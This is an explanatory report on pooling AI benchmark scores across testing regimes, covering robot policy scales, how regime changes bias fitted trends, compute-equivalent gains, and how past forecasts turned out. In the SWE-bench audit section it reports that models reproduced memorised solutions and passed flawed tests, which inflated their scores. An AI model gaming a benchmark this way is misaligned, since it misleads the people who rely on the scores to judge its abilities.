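The ranking of policies doesn't depend on which policies are in the panel, because changing the panel moves every policy's general capability by the same amount. Uneven tuning is a more serious problem. Comparisons between policies go wrong when the policies that link two benchmarks gained more or less from tuning than the policies that ran on only one. If tuning for LIBERO had helped every policy equally, the equation would rate LIBERO as easier, and the comparisons would still hold.

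### How well does the robot scale predict?

The assumptions cannot be tested, but a scale built on them should at least predict new results. Yang and colleagues took each of the 25 linking policies, hid all its results on one benchmark, and predicted them from its results on other benchmarks, for 61 combinations of policy and benchmark in total. Their baseline was the average score of the other policies on the same tasks. They also fitted a model similar to that of Ho and colleagues, with one capability per policy and no offsets. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

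| Hidden benchmark | With offsets | Rosetta Stone style | Average of other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | 3.9 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 18.5 |
| LIBERO | 6.4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| SimplerEnv | 9.4 | 10.1 | 15.5 |
| All | 6.8 | 6.4 | 11.9 |

An error of 6.8 points is an improvement on 11.9, so results on one benchmark carry information about another. The scale also put two hidden policies in the right order 71% to 85% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

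The offsets did not make these predictions better than the simpler model's. An offset describes a setting in which the policy has already run, so the best available guess for a hidden benchmark is an offset of zero. With OpenVLA-OFT's LIBERO results hidden, the scale predicted a score of 58%. The actual score was 97%, and the average of the other policies, 93%, was much closer. Offsets can stop a specialised score from distorting the general ranking, but they can't reveal specialisation on a benchmark where the policy hasn't been tested.

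The links between benchmarks also differ in strength. The scale predicted RoboTwin scores from RoboDojo alone with an error of 8.3 points, compared with 18.5 for the average of the other policies. Its error when predicting from LIBERO alone was 12.9 points, worse than the 10.1 for the average. LIBERO uses one arm and RoboTwin uses two, so it is risky to compare a policy that ran only on one-arm benchmarks with one that ran only on two-arm benchmarks. The test doesn't cover the language models, since each ran on a single benchmark.

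On the study's common scale, a policy's odds of success doubled every 8.5 months on average, and the best policy has improved about ten times as fast since June 2026 as it did before. The recent acceleration doesn't depend on the links, because it also appears within a single benchmark, RoboTwin. The best score on its randomised scenes stayed at 46% for more than a year and then rose to 76% between August and October. The exact rate is less certain. In a check that ranked policies by their average level on the benchmarks they ran, the trend varied from 54 to 203 Elo points a year across 60 versions of the statistical model.

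If the pace since June continues, Yang and colleagues expect the best policy to succeed at least half the time on 90% of RoboDojo's tasks by about September 2027. They report that, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 already scores 65% on RoboDojo, compared with 42% for the best policy in their fit. They could not place Fable properly on the scale because they did not have its results on individual tasks.

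### When is pooling justified?

Scores from two regimes belong on one scale only if enough models have been tested in both, and those models should resemble the ones being compared. Results from fine-tuned robot policies are a poor guide to how a language model without fine-tuning would do on another benchmark. Testing a few language models on LIBERO would help more than testing many more fine-tuned policies.

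A tester can then check how much the effect of the regime varies between the shared models. RoboTwin 2.0, for example, has the same 50 tasks in tidy and randomised scenes. Randomising the scene made a task 424 Elo points harder at the median, but the loss varied between policies with a standard deviation of 262 points. That is more than the 169 points between the first and eighth policies in the overall ranking, so a constant correction from tidy to randomised scenes would be too crude to order the leaders. It could usually separate them from the weakest policies, which are more than 800 points below the best.

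When the effect varies this much, a separate offset for each model and regime is better than a constant, provided that the models have been tested in several regimes. Without that overlap, the offsets mostly reflect the researchers' assumptions. For coding agents, Bulut's results suggest that adding a model effect and a scaffold effect is a reasonable approximation, but 93 models appear in only one scaffold, and researchers can't separate the two effects for those models without testing them in others.

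Whoever builds the scale should test it by hiding all of a model's results in one regime and predicting them, much as Yang and colleagues hid whole benchmarks in their robot study. Hiding scattered scores is too easy a test, because the model's offset in a regime can be estimated from its remaining scores there. When the researchers hid random results, predicted and observed scores differed by at most 3.7 points in any group of predictions, but when they hid a whole benchmark, the difference was up to 8.2 points.

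The rule for choosing scores also has to be the same for every model. Models can be compared on their best scores, if people have made similar efforts to obtain them, or on their scores from a standard harness. Ho and colleagues call for better testing infrastructure so that the scores entering such a scale are comparable.

Finally, the error has to be small compared with the difference in question. With an error of about 7 points, a pooled scale can show that one generation of models is far ahead of another, or roughly place a model that wasn't tested on one of the benchmarks. It can't show whether a lead of two or three points is real; that requires running both models under the same conditions.

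## How does mixing regimes change a fitted trend?

Random errors matter less in a trend line than in a comparison of two models, because they partly cancel out over many scores. Differences between regimes don't cancel out if most of the early scores come from one regime and most of the later ones from another. Benchmarking moved from fine-tuning to few-shot prompts around 2020, and more recently to long reasoning and tools. A line fitted to scores from before and after such a change combines the models' progress with the change in how people tested them.

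### How large is the bias?

Suppose that scores rise by b points a year and that a stronger regime adds a constant g points to any score:

score = a + bt + gR + noise

Here t is the date, a is the starting level, and R is 1 for a score from the stronger regime and 0 for any other. Someone who ignores the regime and fits a straight line by least squares gets this slope:

pooled slope = cov(t, score) / var(t)

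The numerator is the covariance of date and score, which measures how far they rise together, and the denominator is the variance of the dates. Putting the equation for the score into the numerator splits it into parts. The constant a contributes nothing, bt contributes b × var(t), and gR contributes g × cov(t, R). The noise contributes nothing on average if it is unrelated to the date. Dividing by var(t) gives

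pooled slope = b + g × cov(t, R) / var(t)

The fitted line is too steep if the stronger regime became more common over time and too flat if it became less common. If scores from both regimes have the same average date, the covariance between regime and date is zero and mixing them only adds scatter.

In this invented example, few-shot scores rise by 10 points a year and fine-tuning always adds 20 points. The last two columns show the scores a chart would contain if testers changed regime after two years. Each score is from the start of its year.

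| | Few-shot only | Fine-tuned only | Fine-tuned, then few-shot | Few-shot, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 2021 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 2022 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 2023 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| Fitted slope, points a year | 10 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Line reaches 95% | mid-2025 | mid-2023 | mid-2036 | early 2023 |

Counting the years as 0, 1, 2 and 3, the variance of the dates is 1.25. When the fine-tuned scores come first, the covariance is −0.5, so

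pooled slope = 10 + 20 × (−0.5) / 1.25 = 2

Reversing the order changes the sign of the covariance and gives 18. When used to forecast few-shot scores, one mixed line is 11 years too late and the other is more than two years too early.

The bias is smaller in a longer series. With ten annual scores and a change of regime halfway through, the same 20-point gap would raise or lower the fitted slope by about 3 points a year instead of 8. With two scores, as in the ARC-AGI-3 comparison of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, the slope includes the whole gap.

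### Adding the regime to the equation

The obvious fix is to include R in the fitted equation, so that the software estimates g along with b. In the example, this gives the correct slope of 10 and gap of 20, whichever order the regimes come in.

The equation fails if the gap between fine-tuned and few-shot scores changes over time. Suppose fine-tuning adds 20 points in 2020, then 15, 10 and 5. The chart that starts with fine-tuned scores contains 60 and 65 from fine-tuning, then 60 and 70 from few-shot tests. Scores rise by 5 points within the first pair and 10 within the second, and the equation averages the two to get 7.5. The opposite order also gives 7.5. This slope is too low for few-shot scores and too high for fine-tuned ones, and no single slope is correct for both.

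Giving each regime its own slope would solve that problem, but with only two scores per regime, the model would fit any data perfectly, leaving no data to test it. A harder problem is that a real improvement may coincide with the change of regime. If a better training method had appeared in 2022, just as testers switched to fine-tuning, the estimate of g would include both effects. As with the offsets for robot policies, separating them requires testing some models in both regimes.

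### A break in the trend in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a real trend that two lines fit better than one. It examined four measures of capability: Epoch's own capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index based on WeirdML, and the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time).

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, then checked how well each predicted the following six months, to avoid choosing a curve merely because it had more parameters. On every measure except WeirdML, the best choice was a separate line for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Their line starts with a jump and then rises two to three times as fast as the line for other models. A single regime term would have captured the jump but not the faster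 rise.

The split shows that something changed, but we can't tell from it how much was due to test conditions. Reasoning models use more computation during the test, and developers also trained them more heavily with reinforcement learning. Epoch points out that both changes came within the same few months. On each of the three measures, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it followed two straight lines.

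WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

### Why the gap doesn't stay constant

A constant gap in percentage points can't last, because the maximum score is 100%. In the invented example, fine-tuned scores would reach 100% in 2024 and 110% in 2025.

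A gap that is constant in log odds shrinks as scores approach the ceiling. Raising a score from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.25. Applying the same factor to higher scores gives:

| Few-shot score | Fine-tuned score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60.0% | 20.0 |
| 70% | 84.0% | 14.0 |
| 90% | 95.3% | 5.3 |
| 95% | 97.7% | 2.7 |

Reasoning effort shows a similar pattern. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), raising the model's effort setting improved its score on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very hard competition problems, from 25.3% to 65.6%. The gain was 11.5 points on an easier selection of problems, and scores barely changed on benchmarks where the model was already near the ceiling. Because the gains differed this much with the same model and settings, a correction estimated on one of these benchmarks would be badly wrong on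 another.

The gap can also grow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave six models far more tokens than testers normally allow. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and were released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers used one scaffold for every model and made ten attempts at each task.

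| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the two oldest models' scores levelled off at smaller token budgets, while later models' scores generally kept rising with more tokens. A chart that fixes a small budget would therefore understate how quickly the best obtainable score is rising. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range. Even a chart of one benchmark can mix regimes, because FrontierMath's earlier scaffold allowed only 100,000 tokens, a tenth of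 what is now common.

The exact gains are less certain than the differences between benchmarks. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Models could also submit many answers and got credit if any was correct, and in half of the attempts they received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it.

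### Plotting only the record scores

Many trend charts show only records, meaning scores higher than any before them. This suits a chart of the best available AI, because it leaves out small and cheap models that were never meant to get the top score. But if a model has scores from two regimes, only the higher one can be a record, so the chart will normally show the score from the stronger regime. Records will start to come from a stronger regime as soon as one appears, and the resulting jump will look like progress.

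In the invented example, if the few-shot scores come first, every score is a record and the slope is still 18. If the fine-tuned scores come first, the fine-tuned score of 70 from 2021 remains the record until few-shot scores pass it in 2024. The chart shows no progress for two years, even though few-shot scores rose by 10 points in each.

Record scores also tend to rise when more set-ups are tried. If each score has a random error of 3 points, going from one set-up to the best of five over three years would by itself add more than a point a year to the trend.

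Testers also select which models to rerun. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR moved its tests to new software and a new set of tasks, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some models because they had been far from the frontier when they came out and were unlikely to affect the trend. Others were no longer available or, like GPT-3, would have needed large changes to the scaffold. Leaving out GPT-3 avoids adding another regime, but it also leaves fewer early models measured under the new conditions. The new estimates were mostly within the old margins of error, so the change of software and tasks probably didn't distort the trend much.

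Some estimates of algorithmic progress select models in a similar way. MIRI got its figure of 16-fold to 60-fold a year by drawing lines only through models that had reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model. This selection probably favours models that gained a lot from post-training.

A high percentile is a less extreme choice than the maximum. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for thousands of open models on six benchmarks. They estimated the 98th-percentile score of further-trained models at each amount of training compute, avoiding the maximum because outliers were common. On four of the benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period also described the next period well, but on hard mathematics problems newer models kept scoring above the curve.

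Fitting a trend to a high percentile of scores reduces the influence of single lucky results but still favours the best-prepared models. How much this matters depends on the benchmark. Base models scored close to the 98th-percentile curve on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. To prevent differences in regime from affecting a trend, a tester should choose the regime first and look for record scores only within it.

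### Measuring the gap in training compute

Since the same gap in points can mean different things at different scores, researchers sometimes express it as an amount of training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 50%, and a better prompt raises its score to 60%. If a model without the better prompt would need compute C′ to score 60%, then

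compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and solved examples in the prompt scored higher on SuperGLUE than GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and no examples. Both models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger one used about 26 times as much training compute (175 / 6.7). Adding examples therefore raised the smaller model's score more than a 26-fold increase in compute would have. On CoQA, the smaller model with examples scored higher than the 13-billion-parameter model without them, but not higher than the 175-billion-parameter one, so the examples helped about as much as a 2-fold increase in compute.

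Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates from published results for other improvements:

| Improvement | Measured on | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompts | GSM8K | about 9 |
| Calculator, search and other tools | Facts, arithmetic and dates | more than 20 |
| The same tools | Translation | none |
| A trained checker that picks from 100 answers | Mathematics word problems | more than 26 |
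| An agent that searches over possible solutions | Short programming problems | more than 10 |

Most of the surveyed improvements raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, though some methods needed far more computation per answer. The programming agent used about 80 times as much per problem.

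Gains this large can easily be mistaken for progress. Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at six times a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about 11 months of progress and a 26-fold gain about 22 months. Their estimate is very uncertain, but a change of regime could plausibly account for a year or two of apparent progress.

The measure works badly when extra training compute barely improves a score, because C′ then becomes enormous. Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text, got an estimated gain of 1.2 million on competition mathematics problems when it also used majority voting. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausible. The chain-of-thought figure is probably too high as well, because the largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, and the researchers found smaller gains with newer models. Developers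 may also report the benchmarks on which their method looks best. The measure has no meaning for a task that is impossible without a tool, because no amount of training compute would make up the difference.

### Newer estimates for reasoning models

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same idea to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of earlier GPT models, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across three mathematics and science benchmarks and several pairs of models, the central estimate was a roughly tenfold gain, but the true figure could be anywhere from no gain to a hundredfold gain.

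Part of this gain comes from the regime. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended reasoning, so Epoch could separate the effect of additional training from the effect of thinking longer during the test. The two contributed about equally. For a tenfold gain, that would be a factor of about 3.2 each, because the factors multiply. The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

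The gain again depended on the benchmark. With its longest reasoning setting, Claude 3.7 gained four times as much on mock AIME problems as on GPQA. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Because the curve is S-shaped, a small error in a score near the ceiling can also greatly change the estimated compute. Going from 95% to 98% takes more than twice as large a change in log odds as going from 50% to 60%.

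None of these figures is a yearly rate. In its review of software progress, Epoch AI found only one yearly estimate for post-training. It came from Anthropic, which put the gain at threefold a year but called the figure informal and did not explain it.

### When the gain grows with scale

A compute-equivalent gain joins two regimes better than a gap in points does, but it may not be constant either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore treats it as a function of compute. It compares the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

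Developers use more compute every year, so this advantage would grow over time even if neither design changed. The gain from a change of regime can also grow with scale. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompts usually help large models more than small ones. An adjustment measured on small models would then be too small for large ones. If the chain-of-thought scores came later, a trend fitted with that adjustment would be too steep.

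### Predicting few-shot scores from fine-tuned models

Scores from one regime can still help predict scores in another if researchers model how the gap between them changes. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuned results from weak models to predict when stronger models would start to score above chance with few-shot prompts. Few-shot scores can't show this in advance because they stay near chance until then.

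The method uses the pattern that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found on MMLU, where more task training moved the threshold to weaker models. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, measured the threshold for each amount, and extended the pattern down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. They fitted this equation:

accuracy = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B + ΔF

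E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text; stronger models have a lower loss |
| D | Number of fine-tuning examples, or of examples in the prompt for few-shot tests |
| E(D) | Loss below which accuracy starts to rise |
| A, B | How fast accuracy rises past the threshold, and its level before that |
| F | 1 for a fine-tuned model, 0 for a few-shot test |
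| Δ | Small constant gain from fine-tuning |
| k, α, C | Numbers that describe how the threshold moves with more examples |

The term ΔF is a constant gap, like gR in the trend equation. It covers simple things a model learns from training data, such as which answer is most common. On GSM8K, always giving that answer scores 2.6%. Removing ΔF hardly affected the predictions. The moving threshold matters more, because it makes the gap small for very weak models and larger for models that have passed the fine-tuned threshold but not the few-shot one.

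Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, using versions saved at different points in training. They fitted the equation to models with 3 billion parameters, whose few-shot scores were still at or near chance, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one in loss, the margin they counted as success.

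They then held back the best of the small models to see how early the method would work:

| Benchmark | Compute needed to pass the threshold, relative to the best model used |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K result is less secure than it looks because one prediction made with more compute narrowly failed. A factor of two to four is also fairly little warning when developers increase training compute quickly.

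The researchers also studied APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, without knowing how large a model would have to be before its few-shot scores started to rise. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of the problems with few-shot prompts. From fine-tuned results, the researchers predicted that the rise would start at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model that large, so nobody has been able to check the prediction.

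The method requires models trained in similar ways, because it assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. A model trained on a stronger model's answers might break that assumption. The method is also difficult to apply to agents, because their tasks combine many skills and training on a small set of examples may not improve all of them. The equation predicts only the point at which few-shot scores rise above chance, and gives little indication of how high they will eventually go.

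## How have forecasts handled differences in regime, and how did they fare?

A forecaster can avoid converting between regimes by using scores from only one. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) extrapolated only the few-shot scores in the GPT-3 paper, and the average scores of PaLM and GPT-4 were later close to the extrapolated curves. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made two forecasts of coding agents' scores, one for a simple scaffold and one for the best public scaffolds. By early 2026, the top score in a simple scaffold was 23 points above the first forecast, and the best reported score was 6 points below the second.

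### Extrapolating GPT-3's few-shot scores

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of eight sizes on many kinds of task, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Finnveden corrected the few-shot scores for guessing. Where a human score was available, he set the maximum in that correction about 5% above it. He also gave each kind of task equal weight. Otherwise, the largest models' sudden improvement on arithmetic, which had ten benchmarks, about twice the average number, would have made overall progress seem to speed up.

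He then related the scores to each model's loss at predicting text rather than to its size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, more than the small ones could use efficiently, which made the small models unusually good for their size. A line fitted to size would therefore have understated the benefit of building larger models.

Finnveden converted loss into compute using scaling laws, formulas that OpenAI researchers had fitted to predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and amount of training text. For each loss, he found the combination of the two that needed the least compute, and estimated that compute as six times their product, the same approximation that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used. The conversion was rough, since GPT-3's training took about six times as much compute as this method gives for its loss.

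Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times as much compute, and that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much would more likely than not be enough.

He thought that strong few-shot results would mean more than strong fine-tuned ones. A fine-tuned model can match people on a single dataset by finding statistical quirks in its training examples, and a model given 100 examples or fewer has less chance to find them. If one model could match people on almost every benchmark with so few examples, it could probably learn many other tasks from a few examples too, including some economically valuable ones.

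This argument assumes that the model gets most of its practice from the examples in the prompt. That was more plausible for GPT-3 than for later models, whose developers often added questions and answers to the original training data.

### Testing the curves on PaLM and GPT-4

Google's PaLM, which used about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3, provided the first test. In *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), Finnveden added PaLM's scores to the unchanged curves. On average, the scores were right on the trend. PaLM scored above it on SuperGLUE and below it on factual questions, sentence completion and questions about what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden noted that PaLM's developers claimed to have improved their methods since GPT-3, so one might have expected PaLM to beat the curves.

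When Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4 in May 2023, he ran into mismatched regimes. Google had published one-shot scores for PaLM-2, so he compared them with the one-shot scores of GPT-3 and PaLM. PaLM-2's scores were consistent with the trend, but this was a weak test because his estimates of its training compute differed by a factor of 3.6.

OpenAI had published few-shot scores for GPT-4 on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. Finnveden graphed these four separately and left out PaLM-2, which didn't have few-shot scores on all of them. GPT-4 scored above the curve on ARC, on the curve for HellaSwag and below the curve on the other two, and its average was again on the trend. He had fitted these curves to PaLM as well as GPT-3, and GPT-4 used only about eight times as much compute as PaLM, so neither few-shot test reached far beyond the data.

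Finnveden kept to one regime, which left four benchmarks, all nearly solved. Errors in opposite directions also offset each other in the averages. Even so, the results suggest that a few-shot trend can hold for the next, larger generation of similar models.

The conversion to compute held up less well. In 2023, Finnveden replaced OpenAI's scaling laws with DeepMind's newer Chinchilla laws, under which a model needs less compute to perform equally well. This change led him to forecast faster progress even before he added any new scores.

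### Two forecasts for coding agents

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted scores in two steps, but they started from a model's release date. The first step predicts its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses and choose the better one. The second turns that rating into a benchmark score:

Elo rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × Elo rating + f)

Here c, d, e and f are fitted numbers, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Rosetta Stone model. The researchers fitted the straight line only to models that had set a record when they came out, but fitted the S-curve to all models.

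They compared this method with five others on 38 models from a newer version of the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table shows the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
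|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component of benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The principal component worked best, but the researchers chose Elo because almost every leading model had a rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores.

The backtest was easier than the real task because some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the real forecast covered almost a year. The leaderboard uses the same settings for all models, so the backtest couldn't show how changing the scaffold would affect the forecast.

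For the lower forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified in one simple scaffold. The scaffold gave each model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited it to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.1% of the problems in this scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it, where its odds of success were 3.3 times as high. The best scaffolds usually let a model use more computation, and their developers often write separate prompts for steps such as finding the bug and testing the repair.

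In a third set-up, on Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 38.0% and GPT-4o scored 29.8%. GPT-4o gained 9.2 points over its 20.6% in the simple scaffold, nearly twice Claude's gain.

The researchers forecast scores for January 2026 and the date when an agent would reach 90%. They also made both forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems.

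| Benchmark | Scaffold | January 2026 | Date of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best public | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | Simple | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench | Best public | 66% | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changed the forecast date for reaching a 90% score by almost two years. The difference was smaller on Cybench, probably because far fewer people had tried to build good scaffolds for it.

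The higher forecast, 87%, mixes regimes. Pimpale and colleagues fitted it to scores from their own simple scaffold and from public leaderboards, where almost every entry used a different scaffold. Including the simple scaffold's scores pulls the curve down. But if the public entries mostly used the strongest models, the mixture also makes the curve too steep, as happens when a stronger regime becomes more common over time, so it is hard to tell whether mixing the data made the forecast too high or too low.

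### What agents scored in early 2026

The SWE-bench team tests models with mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop that gives each model only a command line. Its scores are the most comparable to the lower forecast. According to the SWE-bench website, the agent reached 65% in July 2025, 11 points above the forecast for January 2026.

Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, reports a new run on the latest models. The table compares four models' scores from that run with their developers' own scores. The developer's score for Claude comes from Kanchwala (2025), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*, and the others come from Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results.

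| Model | Uniform scaffold | Developer's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 78.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 80.0% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 77.8% | 5.0 |

Opus 4.5 had the top score in the uniform scaffold, 76.8%, which was 22.8 points above the forecast of 54%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, in tenth place, scored 70.0%. The higher forecast, 87%, was about 6 points too high. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score from anyone in late February was 80.9%.

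The two forecasts were 33 points apart, but the average gap in the table is less than 5 points. Scores can't exceed 100%, but that explains only part of the narrowing. If a better scaffold had still multiplied the odds of success by 3.3, Opus 4.5 would have reached about 92%, but its developer's set-up multiplied the odds by only 1.3. Newer models may depend less on the scaffold, which would fit Epoch AI's view that weaker models are more sensitive to it. The comparison isn't exact, because the 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best of many public attempts, while the scores in the table come from each developer's own set-up.

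### A ceiling below the forecast

The flaws that OpenAI found in the benchmark make the higher forecast difficult to judge. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, or about 82, which is 16.4% of the full set of 500. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description didn't specify. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%.

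If a model could solve none of the 82 flawed problems, its highest possible score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

This is below the forecast of 87%. A model that scored 80.9% might therefore have solved up to 97% of the sound problems.

But scores can exceed this ceiling, because a model that has seen a solution can pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a setting that wasn't in the description, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI also tested models from Anthropic and Google, and all of them could reproduce solutions or details of the problem text for some tasks. Leaks therefore raised scores even though the flaws lowered them. They would have done so in the uniform scaffold too, so they may explain part of the lower forecast's error.

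### How much of the error came from the regime?

Comparing the lower forecast with the best reported score would exaggerate its error. The difference has two parts:

80.9 − 54 = (76.8 − 54) + (80.9 − 76.8) = 22.8 + 4.1

The 4.1 points come from changing the set-up for Opus 4.5. The other 22.8 points remain when the forecast and the outcome both use a simple scaffold. Some of that remainder may still be due to the regime, because the two simple scaffolds differ in their tools and limits. Measuring how much would require running the same models in both scaffolds.

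Reasoning models probably caused much of the rest. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for models that reason at length. Their data gave little sign of how large the effect would be, since OpenAI's o1 scored 34.2% in their scaffold, barely above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Longer reasoning during the test is part of the regime, while reinforcement learning before the test changes the model itself. Comparing effort settings gives some idea of how much the extra reasoning contributes. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* cites Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified at medium effort and beat it by 4.3 points at high effort. Moving from medium to high effort therefore added about 4 points, a small part of the 22.8-point error. Medium effort already includes some reasoning, so the full effect of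 reasoning during the test could be larger, but the comparison suggests that most of the error came from better models.

Using chat ratings may also have made the forecast too low. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost identical ratings, 1285 and 1284, but their scores in the simple scaffold were 12.5 points apart. If developers then trained their models more heavily on coding, SWE-bench scores could have risen faster than a forecast based on chat ratings would suggest.

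### How METR handles changes of scaffold

METR's time horizon series covers models from GPT-2 onward, so its testers have had to deal with several changes of scaffold. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. Testers first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a suitable scaffold and fix obvious faults. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Different models can therefore have different scaffolds, but testers don't choose a scaffold by its score on the final tasks.

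Most of the estimates come from two scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and continues. In Triframe, one copy of the model generates advice before each action, others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. In preliminary tests, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that this approach misses much of the progress in 2025, which came from coding products such as Claude Code and Codex. METR tested that idea directly in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). It estimated each model's horizon in the product and in its usual scaffold, then repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the results. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe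 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

The test is good evidence that METR's own scaffolds don't hold these two models back on its tasks. It doesn't show that the products are of little use to programmers, who can check and correct the work as they go. In METR's tasks no one does this, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

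When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK's AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both.

| Model | Vivaria, minutes | Inspect, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
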